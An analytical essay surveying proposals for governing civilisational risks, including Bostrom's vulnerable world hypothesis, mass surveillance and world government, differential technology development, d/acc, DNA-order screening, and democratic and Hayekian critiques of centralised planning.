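AI could create all four types of vulnerability. It would create a Type-1 vulnerability if it gave millions of untrained people the skills of an expert virologist. Bostrom himself classes a race to build superintelligence as Type-2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. He also cites research suggesting that AI, together with better sensors and drones, is already making it harder for some states to protect their nuclear weapons from a first strike. A Type-2b vulnerability might arise if every company gained by handing a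 few more decisions to machines, until people had lost control of things that nobody meant to give up. A treaty against racing would help with the Type-2a race, but not with a Type-0 case in which developers who have all agreed to wait and test thoroughly still wrongly conclude that a system is safe.

### How many attackers would the police have to stop?

A rough calculation shows what a Type-1 vulnerability demands. Suppose that ten million people are able to carry out a devastating attack, and that in any year one in a million of them is willing to try. The expected number of attempts is then

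10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 a year.

If the police stop a fraction *s* of them, 10 × (1 − *s*) succeed each year. To limit this to one a century, or 0.01 a year, *s* has to be 0.999. Stopping 99 per cent of attackers would be an exceptional record, but one would still succeed every ten years.

Even stopping 99.9 per cent of attacks isn't very reassuring. If the attacks are independent and an average of one a century gets through, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will get through in any given century. Getting that down to 10 per cent would require stopping about 99.99 per cent.

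The figures are invented, but they can be used to compare restricting access with policing. If only ten thousand people could carry out the attack, the expected number of attempts would be one a century even without policing. Cutting the number of capable people by a factor of a thousand therefore reduces expected attacks as much as catching 999 of every thousand attackers. This is a reason to restrict access wherever the technology has an ingredient that somebody can restrict.

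Biology may be such a case. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited, describes a 2004 proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church. Companies that manufacture DNA to order would automatically compare each order with a list of known pathogens and query any close match. Honest customers would hardly notice. Several companies adopted the idea, but a single company that doesn't screen can supply everybody who wants to avoid screening.

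### Four ways out

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish preventive policing, or establish global governance. He expects little from the first two.

Stopping all invention would be practically impossible, and permanent stagnation would itself count as an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular inventions makes more sense. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. Speeding up the development of defences relative to weapons may also buy time. Neither approach helps if destruction keeps its advantage over defence however far technology advances.

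Changing motives is most promising for Type-2a, where a few governments make the decisions. Finland and Sweden, for example, don't fear a first strike from each other. Changing motives is less promising for Type-2b. Bostrom guesses that half of humanity would take a harmful action for a private gain of less than 1 per cent of income. Making people altruistic enough to refuse any gain below 2 per cent would save the world only if the gain fell between those two figures.

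For Type-1, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The arithmetic behind this is reasonable, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. Suppose that 8,000 people are willing to attack, and that the number required is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or in any further tenfold range. Halving the number of willing people to 4,000 then lowers the chance that there are enough of them by log 2 / log 8,000, or about 8 per cent.

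That estimate leaves out policing, however. If the police already stop 99.9 per cent of attacks, halving the number of attempts also halves the number that succeed. Bostrom calls changing motives a useful adjunct to other measures, and it may be a better one than his percentages suggest. Landry's communities could make a surveillance state safer, or let people manage with less surveillance, though they could never replace the police.

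### The freedom tag and the world authority

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing would involve. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. When something looks suspicious, the software sends the recordings to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and hides faces unless an investigation needs them, and both software and people monitor the officers. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have.

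Tags would do little about a safe first strike, in which the dangerous actors are states. Bostrom admits they might even make matters worse, since states relied on their firm hold over their own populations to fight the bloodiest wars in history. A race between states calls for global governance, by which he means an authority that can forbid the dangerous act and inspect everybody. The worst Type-1 cases would require both remedies, because one unpoliced country could be enough to let a fatal pathogen out. He compares a state that refused to install the surveillance, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. His hypothesis doesn't require the authority to be shared, and would also be satisfied by a superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency.

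Bostrom thinks the capacity may have to exist before anyone knows which threat it will be needed for. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades and still did not disarm, so a clear danger doesn't guarantee agreement. A dangerous biological discovery might give only days or hours of warning, whereas the tags would take years to introduce. One compromise is to build the system and leave it mostly switched off. He concedes that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism" and some risk that somebody uses the system to impose totalitarian rule.

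Bostrom argues that these powers could reduce crime, increase trust between strangers and end war between states. He warns that they could also make despots impossible to overthrow, help majorities hunt down people with unpopular opinions, and make citizens bland because everything they say is on the record. A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. He does not decide whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, but says the hypothesis gives people a reason to favour such powers, roughly in proportion to the chance that it is true. He thinks it would be prudent to start with modest measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories.

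### The risk of permanent tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan had described the worst outcome eleven years earlier, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by luck. He argues that they softened when new leaders, less committed than the old, would no longer accept the sacrifices needed to maintain them. The regimes' failures did not bring them down, since Stalin and Mao were entirely secure while millions starved.

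Those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from other countries and eventually falls so far behind that they can remove it. A world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no rivals. Its officials would have nothing to compare it with, and they could easily follow the rule "Avoid all change".

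So of Bostrom's two remedies, global government should worry people more than surveillance. Caplan thinks better surveillance alone would hardly help a tyranny last longer, since the Soviet regime kept its population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat to it came from secret sceptics inside the party. But AI weakens this reassurance, because a tag that records every official to prevent abuse would also help a dictator find out which of his colleagues had doubts.

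In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. The careers charity 80,000 Hours is less worried. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate its competitors, internal resistance and social change. These obstacles are serious, but a world authority built for safety would already have that dominance, and a would-be tyrant would only need to capture it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere else to go.

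Caplan also argues that tyrannies are bad at noticing danger, because reporting a looming disaster sounds like disloyalty. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A tyrannical world state might therefore prevent terrorism but still suffer a Type-0 accident. Bostrom grants in a note that leaders with such powers might become either more or less foolish.

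*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accuses Bostrom of offering surveillance and world government as a one-size-fits-all antidote. A commenter replied that Bostrom discusses their dangers himself, and he does, though briefly. He also suggests that control of a surveillance system could be split so that several independent bodies have to consent before anyone can use it. His other answer is that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one that a panicking government would build after the first attack. This last argument has some force, because governments do take emergency powers after disasters.

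Neither removes a difficulty that Bostrom's low threshold creates. Civilisation could probably recover from losing 15 per cent of its people but not, by definition, from a permanent tyranny. If the tags and the world authority cut the chance of devastation this century by 20 percentage points but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by one, they would be worth adopting only if permanent tyranny were less than 20 times as bad as devastation. People who care about all future generations may well think it is far worse than that. The measures are much easier to defend when the danger is extinction, which is also permanent. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis about extinction but sets it aside.

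Nielsen is also uneasy about the remedy and suspects there are other ways out, but he asks whether people could design surveillance that makes them freer. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, yet serious abuses seem rare. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so he expects designers could improve them a great deal. He suggests aiming for "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees of people's liberties, and thinks safe AI might follow from it. Provably safe AI protects the world only if everybody builds AI that way, and a surveillance system could catch those who don't. He hasn't worked out a design, and he acknowledges that Apple lacks the power of life and death, which an authority able to stop every attacker would need.

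### Collapse without a black ball

All of Bostrom's types of vulnerability begin with a dangerous invention or discovery. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim proposes a fifth type, in which harmless inventions and discoveries accumulate until the whole system collapses. He links it to Schmachtenberger's second generator function, which concerns systems that become more complicated and more fragile.

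His simplest model is a system that stops if any of its parts stops. If part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ).

If 100 parts each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 63 per cent. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could borrow from its neighbours. Now it may need satellites, microchips and distant servers, and its neighbours may be unable to help when these fail because they depend on the same ones. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut.

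By the same formula, giving each of the 100 parts an independent and equally reliable spare cuts the system's risk of failure from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent, because a part and its spare must both fail. Manheim therefore needs to explain why people won't provide enough spares. He says that a firm spends too little on preventing failures that would also bring down others, because the most it can lose is its own existence. Moderate spending may even make matters worse, by making failures rare enough for people to build something much larger on top of the system before it breaks.

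This explains why large breakdowns will happen better than it explains why civilisation would end. The argument that civilisation would end also requires that failures spread or coincide, and that people be unable to return to simpler methods. Manheim calls these claims uncertain but plausible. He also acknowledges that engineers have deliberately built computer networks that tolerate faults, so fragility is not inevitable.

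If Manheim is even partly right, freedom tags would be useless against this danger, because no criminal is involved. He thinks global governance and limits on technology could still help, but he would direct research towards resilience. A single worldwide surveillance network might add to the problem, since everyone would depend on it.

### Bostrom on AI since 2025

Bostrom's recent proposal for AI is much milder than a world authority. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests that one or more companies could develop artificial general intelligence under rules set by a government, while people all over the world buy shares in them. According to the abstract, the model could include international agreements to whatever extent is desirable and feasible. In a preamble, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or rather something the status quo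 partly resembles, and says he does not have very high conviction in it. He considers it more inclusive and practical than plans modelled on the Manhattan Project or on CERN, the European physics laboratory, especially if little time remains.

In Bostrom's terms, wide shareholding is a remedy for a Type-2a race. A country that owns part of the leading company has less reason to overtake or sabotage it. However, shared ownership does not stop a lone attacker, so the proposal does not narrow the policing gap.

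Bostrom has also written about when to build superintelligence. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes his working paper on the subject as a mathematical case for cautious acceleration from the standpoint of people who already exist. He had already observed in a note in the 2019 paper that existing people are dying of old age anyway, so someone who cares mainly about them may find that waiting for safer technology would lead to more deaths than the black ball would.

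## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Some writers on existential risk would leave most of society's institutions as they are and focus on choosing which technologies to build first. They think this is more practical because a single funder can pay for a vaccine laboratory this year, while a new culture or a world police force would take decades to build, if anyone can build one at all.

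Bostrom named this approach differential technological development in 2002. He thought people probably couldn't stop the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast technologies develop and sometimes which comes first. In biotechnology, for example, they could promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) suggests delaying or halting technologies that increase risk while advancing three kinds that reduce it. Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, defines the three in a later chapter, also titled *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself, like the code locks that the United States began adding to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A defensive technology reduces the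 harm the dangerous one can do without changing it, like new encryption that quantum computers could not break. A substitute does the same job with less risk, like solar panels in place of coal.

Suppose a weapon is ten years away and the defence against it fifteen, leaving people exposed for five years. Bringing the defence forward by three years and delaying the weapon by two would close the gap. Sandberg gives the historical example of vaccines, which did not have to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

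Early spending can have a large effect. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it to about 11 per cent of the original price (0.8¹⁰). The first buyers paid a lot for poor panels, but their purchases made later ones cheap enough to compete with coal.

### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries about who would control the protective technologies. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quotes his complaint that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". His alternative is d/acc, or decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which he introduced in 2023 and developed in *d/acc* (2025). He argues that people should speed up technologies that make defence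 easier than attack, and choose ones that don't give more power to a central authority.

He thinks the two aims support each other. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects either constant danger or a ruler who offers protection and then stays in power permanently. He cites Bostrom's freedom tags as an example of defence with too much central control, and argues that the central authority can itself cause the disaster. He says that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid pandemic (this is still disputed), and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.

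Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that people stop with air filters, pocket virus detectors and vaccines that any modern hospital can make. To see how this might work, suppose each infected person would normally infect four others. If filters and ventilation halve that number, and 60 per cent of people then take precautions that keep them from passing the virus on, each case leads to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 new ones and the outbreak dies out. The other 40 per cent don't have to cooperate, which is a great advantage over any plan that fails if anyone refuses.

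The criticism he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They said superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon to build all these defences, so people also had to slow down the dangerous work. In reply, he first suggests making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the harm it does, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment an AI takes over, so that they have a reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, he wants the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. In one design, industrial AI hardware would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would cover every machine or none, so they couldn't favour one company. But bodies that can switch off most of the world's AI are a central authority, so d/acc still involves central control in the case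 that worries its critics most.

### Who pays for safety

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) treats safety as something a society can undersupply. Markets supply it well when a danger harms customers quickly and visibly. For example, the de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet, and three crashed in its first year. Sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer planes. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that airline deaths per passenger have since fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years.

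Markets supply too little safety when the harm is slow, hard to see or borne by other people. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. This protected their customers but damaged the ozone layer. Scientists took decades to understand the damage, and governments had to agree a treaty to stop it. Nielsen adds that Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, had been looking for substitutes for over a decade and was well placed to sell them. A treaty is easier to agree when the biggest polluter can profit from it, which is a good argument for developing substitutes early.

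AI companies likewise have commercial reasons to stop their chatbots from insulting customers, but much less reason to pay for air filters in schools in case somebody uses AI to design a virus. A tax on dangerous AI could in theory correct this, but Nielsen points out that three American administrations put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $50, less than $10 and more than $200, and the danger from an AI system is much harder to price. Governments may have to require protection directly, as they do with fire codes. By 2014, fire safety cost the United States more than $300 billion a year.

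### Ćirković's two proposals

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, wants to identify dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he criticises Bostrom for treating invention as drawing balls at random from an urn, then relying on police and governments to cope with whatever comes out.

He therefore first proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that shows which earlier inventions each one depends on. Researchers would mark the dangerous branches so that people could avoid them. They would extend the map beyond present knowledge through exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They could also combine expert surveys, patent records and simulations, using methods that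 tolerate vague or conflicting answers. He compares the map to a good mechanic's mental picture of a car, which omits most details but shows what each part does and which parts are likely to fail.

Ćirković anticipates the objection that technology is too complex to map. He replies that many things once called impossible later became routine, and he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for instance, said nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. But a list of such mistakes leaves out the problems that really were too hard. Mechanics know which parts fail because so many cars have broken down, but nobody has experience of inventions that end civilisations. A map of the near neighbours of existing technologies seems more achievable, and would still be useful. It would also be dangerous to publish, because a doomsday cult could use it to find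 the easiest ways to destroy civilisation.

Ćirković's second proposal is to shrink the apocalyptic residual by countering totalitarianism. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. Some adopt its contempt for life, while others suffer under it and come to hate humanity. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, is an example of the second group. Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and years later she invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković would limit the influence of totalitarian movements, avoid policies that make societies more totalitarian, and try to deradicalise people who already want to destroy civilisation. He expects deradicalisation to be easier with those who opposed a totalitarian regime, because they probably still have a moral sense to appeal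 to.

A novel is weak evidence for this, and even in the novel Ye's main ally is an American billionaire radicalised by ecological ideology. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan. Ćirković is more convincing when he warns that surveillance could create enemies. If surveillance drove twice as many people to attack, police who had needed to stop 99.9 per cent of attacks would have to stop 99.95 per cent to keep everyone equally safe. The government would probably respond with more surveillance.

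He offers both proposals as additions to Bostrom's policies. He accepts that in an unlucky world something like the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary, but wants to know how much people can do before they resort to it.

### A worked case: screening DNA orders

Companies already use one protective technology of this kind when they screen DNA orders, as George Church proposed in 2004. Screening defends against people who want to make a dangerous virus and need to buy the DNA. Nielsen wrote in 2024 that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium carried out roughly 80 per cent of DNA synthesis and screened orders voluntarily. They checked the customer and compared the ordered sequence with a database of regulated pathogens. If the sequence was too similar to one in the database and the customer did not have permission to order it, they refused the order and reported it to the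 authorities.

The other 20 per cent weakens screening more than its size suggests. Suppose only members screen, they catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and half of all attackers know which companies to avoid. Those attackers get through. The other half choose a supplier at random and reach a member 80 per cent of the time, so screening stops 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36 per cent of attackers overall. If every company screened, it would stop 90 per cent.

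Even 90 per cent is probably too high. Nielsen says the screening of 2024 was easy to evade, and a newly designed virus might not resemble anything in the database. An attacker with a benchtop machine for making DNA wouldn't need the companies. Defensive work also trains people who could become attackers. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax expert at a US army biodefence laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

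Researchers have proposed improvements to DNA screening, and a collaboration called SecureDNA has built several into a prototype. Encryption can hide a customer's order from the screening service and keep the list of dangerous sequences secret. Companies could also keep encrypted records of past orders, and if a new pathogen appeared, an authority could use something like a search warrant to find out who had ordered it. But better software doesn't help if a company won't use it, so every country where companies make DNA would have to require screening.

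Safety technologies often have this weakness, because the people who run the dangerous technology have to install them. Defensive technologies depend less on those people's cooperation. For example, an air filter protects a school whether or not the attacker's supplier screened his order.

### Whether anyone can tell defence from attack

Sandberg doesn't think predicting a technology's effects is hopeless, though he gives two examples of people getting it wrong. Hiram Maxim claimed that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers then used it to help design the stealth bomber. Prediction is easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, or when the danger comes from its defining feature. Physicists knew long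 before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones.

Nielsen thinks any deep enough understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Biologists who want to use viruses to deliver gene therapies must learn to control how a virus spreads and evades the immune system, and someone designing a pandemic would need the same knowledge. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data, and the finished model was very bad at producing viruses that infect humans. Nielsen thinks people could almost certainly restore this ability quickly with further training. So although people can identify many finished products that would be hard to use as weapons, such as air filters, they often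 can't separate the underlying science into safe and dangerous kinds.

People who support differential technological development may still disagree about the order in which technologies should arrive. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help design defences against nanorobots. Sandberg reports that some people still argue for a cautious but speedy approach to AI for similar reasons, while alignment researchers want safety methods to advance faster than AI's abilities.

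### Whether defence can win in every field

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence, because defence would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were five such weapons and defence had an independent 80 per cent chance of working against each, the chance of it working against all five would be only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

Nielsen also worries about "dominant recipes for ruin", cheap and easy methods of destruction that would be extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what else people had invented. He thinks some kind of self-replicating machine might be one. The only protection would be to stop people from developing the technology, which would require a ban.

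Even a workable defence may come too late, because people can discover a threat much faster than institutions can respond to it. Economic models differ on whether slowing down helps. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), slower expansion allows more time for protective measures, but in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), faster science helps defenders because large organisations gain new abilities before small ones do.

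The prospects for defending against pandemics look better. Nielsen credits Carl Shulman with the observation that a square foot of high-security biological laboratory costs only a small multiple of a square foot of San Francisco property. A rich society that was frightened enough could therefore probably afford to make its buildings much safer.

### How much agreement it takes

Changing the order of inventions by slowing some of them down largely requires coordination that the world lacks. Suppose 20 laboratories could each build something dangerous, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Sandberg finds that bans work best when the equipment is large and visible, few people want the technology and a single body makes the decision, though none of the bans he examined was completely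 effective.

He also points out that the same reasoning favours protective projects. If 20 funders each have a 5 per cent chance of recognising a good vaccine project, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pay for it. Starting such a project therefore takes much less agreement than stopping a dangerous one, although a single funder may not be able to afford the factories and the filters.

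Since 2025, some researchers have proposed using AI to make agreement easier. The research organisation Forethought, for example, wants people to build AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and verification first. Forecasts could show rivals where a race is likely to lead. AI negotiators could search for a deal that dozens of parties would accept, and verification tools could check whether the parties were keeping to it.

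Verification may be the most valuable of these, since rivals sometimes reject a deal they would like only because they can't check that the other side is obeying it. Nielsen mentions physical zero-knowledge proofs, a promising method from outside AI that could let nuclear inspectors confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works.

Even when everyone can check a deal, someone still has to enforce it. If ten fishing boats carried reliable trackers, everyone would know who had broken the quota, but someone would still have to fine the owner. And if each owner hoped to drive the others out of business, they might never agree on a quota. Some of these tools could also do harm, since a general could use a better forecast to judge when a first strike would succeed. The tools still seem worth building early, because even two rivals could use them to reach a deal without waiting for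 the rest of the world.

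## The case against designing a civilisation

Every plan so far, from Landry's communities to Bostrom's freedom tags, needs somebody to decide which dangers matter and what people should give up to avoid them. Critics raise three objections, and a plan that meets one may still be open to another. They say that the people deciding represent hardly anyone, that they can't know enough to plan well, and that ordinary precautions would remove most of the risk anyway.

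### Whose catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp criticise Bostrom, Ord and the research tradition around them, which they call the techno-utopian approach. They say it rests on three beliefs: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they think adding happy people improves the world. Strong longtermists hold that at least some decisions should depend on what is best for the very distant future. Probably few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men.

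These beliefs matter more because they shaped the definition of existential risk. In his later work, Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find this hard to accept.

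The disagreement is dangerous because the number of people who could one day exist is so large. Cremer and Kemp cite a calculation in which Bostrom allows a 1 per cent chance that this number is 10⁵⁴. Lowering the probability of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ would then save, on average, 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² lives. Anyone who acted on this calculation could justify sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's prospects. Cremer and Kemp don't think most people who accept the reasoning want that, but they fear that somebody else will use it, as Stalin used Marx's.

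They use "response risk" to mean the danger that a remedy itself does harm. Most of their evidence concerns emergency powers. The Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the government detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size of the disaster. This is only suggestive, because governments may reach for such powers when a disaster is worse in ways the study didn't measure. Their best point is that the armies, technology firms and powerful states that build many of the most dangerous technologies would also run the surveillance. A freedom officer who could arrest a member of a cult would therefore have little power over the ministry that employs him.

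Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate questions that the usual definition of existential risk mixes. Scientists can study how likely a global catastrophe or human extinction is without first agreeing on how bad extinction would be or what sort of society is worth having. Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to state their moral assumptions, borrow methods from climate science and disaster studies, and recruit colleagues who think differently. Citizens' assemblies would then examine the policies that researchers recommend, and ordinary citizens would have to approve them. Cremer and Kemp think bans should be among the options. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 convention prohibited military weather modification, and the ban seems to have curtailed further research.

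They argue that assemblies would be wiser as well as fairer, because diverse groups make fewer mistakes than small groups of similar experts. That depends on how good the individual judgments are. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If each has a 45 per cent chance, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time. Democracies have a good record of preventing famines, which suggests that voters judge familiar dangers better than chance, but nobody has a record on dangers that can happen only once.

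Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which Cremer and Kemp criticise, contains a possible answer to the charge about values. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and only then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. They object that nobody can tell which futures to guard against without first deciding which ones are bad. This is a good objection for dystopias, but it is weaker for extinction, since they accept that nearly everybody wants to avoid it.

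Bostrom could also reply that his case for surveillance doesn't need the definition Cremer and Kemp attack, since his 2019 threshold is measured in deaths and lost income. He could add that a new pathogen might leave only days to act, while an assembly takes months. But an assembly could decide in advance which powers a government may use and when they lapse. The Patriot Act is a bigger problem for Cremer and Kemp, because elected senators passed it by 98 votes to 1. They would probably say that frightened politicians are a poor substitute for citizens who have had time to think. That is fair, but it means their case depends on a kind of democracy that no country has yet used for its largest decisions.

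Neither Schmachtenberger nor Landry is a techno-utopian in this sense. Landry starts from the health of people, communities and the natural world, and he has said publicly that a choice affecting a thousand people should draw on the wisdom of a thousand. So they have already published much of their answer. But Schmachtenberger sees no way to meet his more specific conditions while private property exists, and an assembly in almost any country would surely vote to keep it. His published answer is that nobody would have to join the new society, and that others would copy it because it worked better. That seems legitimate for the volunteers, but it doesn't settle what they may do to a neighbour who declines to join and starts making pathogens.

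Following Hannah Arendt, *Endgame Philosophy* also argues that no political system can permanently stop people from harming one another, and that genocidal thinking begins with attempts to solve the problem once and for all by dictating what a human being may be. The comparison applies to plans that work only if people stop being rivals, but it is unfair to people who only want small reforms, such as better ways of holding meetings. Arendt's own remedy was to build durable public institutions and shared long-term goods, which is a modest form of civilisation design.

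### From the hazard to the people it strikes

If a planner can't choose people's values for them, she might still make them harder to kill. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, use a formula from disaster studies:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is whatever makes a society break when the danger arrives, such as weak buildings. Exposure is where the two meet, as when people put weak buildings on a fault line.

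New Orleans lies between the Gulf of Mexico, Lake Pontchartrain and the Mississippi. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flood has a 2 per cent chance of striking in any year, that 400,000 people live in its path, and that it kills one in 200 of them. The expected toll is 0.02 × 400,000 × 1/200 = 40 deaths a year. Nobody can prevent hurricanes, so an analyst who looks only at the hazard has little to suggest. An evacuation plan that cut the death rate to a tenth of that level would prevent 36 of those 40 deaths. Permanently moving half the residents away would prevent 20.

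After Hurricane Katrina, some people argued for abandoning New Orleans. The government instead spent billions on rebuilding it and gave residents incentives to return, knowing the city would still be unsafe. Liu and colleagues don't condemn this. People stay in dangerous places because of culture, history and identity, and the formula can't show whether a home is worth the risk. The scheme therefore leaves open Cremer and Kemp's question of who should decide.

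It also supports Schmachtenberger's complaint that people who tackle dangers one at a time miss what the dangers have in common. A society with spare food, trusted authorities and several kinds of staple crop would cope better with a war, an epidemic or a volcanic winter. But these improvements can be made through laws and budgets, without a new economic order. The idea has also reached official bodies. According to *What could go wrong?*, a 2023 report for the UN's disaster-risk office looks at hazards that could escalate into global catastrophe and defines them by the vulnerabilities and exposures they combine with.

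The formula is of little use when the hazard is large enough. If a physics experiment destroyed the planet, no evacuation plan would help, and Liu and colleagues accept that people have to deal with such hazards directly. They also warn that a society that repairs one weakness may create another, just as a doctor can harm a patient during treatment, which is called iatrogenesis.

### What a planner cannot know

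In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper contrasted two kinds of social reformer. The utopian engineer settles on an ideal society and then plans the steps towards it. The piecemeal engineer looks for the worst present evil and tries to reduce it. Popper accepted state action, and his examples of piecemeal reform include unemployment insurance and budgets designed to counter a depression.

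He preferred small changes because people can learn from them. If a government reforms ten institutions at once and crime rises, any of the 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1) possible combinations of reforms could be responsible. Some people will complain about any great upheaval, so rulers who mean to finish a large plan must ignore complaints, including those that would have told them it was failing. The plan may also take so long that the next generation no longer wants the ideal it was meant to achieve.

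Friedrich Hayek made a different argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, published the same year. Much useful knowledge consists of local facts that soon change, such as which lorry is half empty today, and no planning office could collect them in time. Prices let people respond to such facts without knowing them. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why.

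In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott collected examples of planned schemes that failed. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to count and sell. The first crop did well, but the second grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that fed the soil. Between 1973 and 1976, the Tanzanian government moved at least five million people into planned villages. Many of the villages were beside roads, where officials could reach them, and far from the fields the villagers knew how to farm. Scott thought the worst disasters required four things together: a state that simplifies society in order to see and count it, great confidence in scientific planning, the power to impose a plan, and a public too weak to resist.

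None of this rules out a quota on fishing. Suppose biologists find that the bay can support only four of the ten boats each day. To choose the best four, an official would need to know every owner's costs and skill, and the owners would have a reason to lie. She could instead issue four permits and let the owners trade them, so that those who can earn most from a day at sea would pay most for the permits. She would then need to know only how many boats the bay can support, because the owners would use their own knowledge of their costs and skill to decide what a permit is worth. Hayek himself accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices don't deal properly with factory smoke or deforestation, and that some other form of regulation is needed.

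The knowledge objection therefore gets stronger as a plan gets more detailed. Officials enforcing a ban must be able to recognise what is forbidden. Officials setting a tax must also estimate the harm, and the carbon estimates from the three American administrations that Nielsen mentions differed by a factor of more than twenty. Planners designing a whole economy would need to know nearly everything about it.

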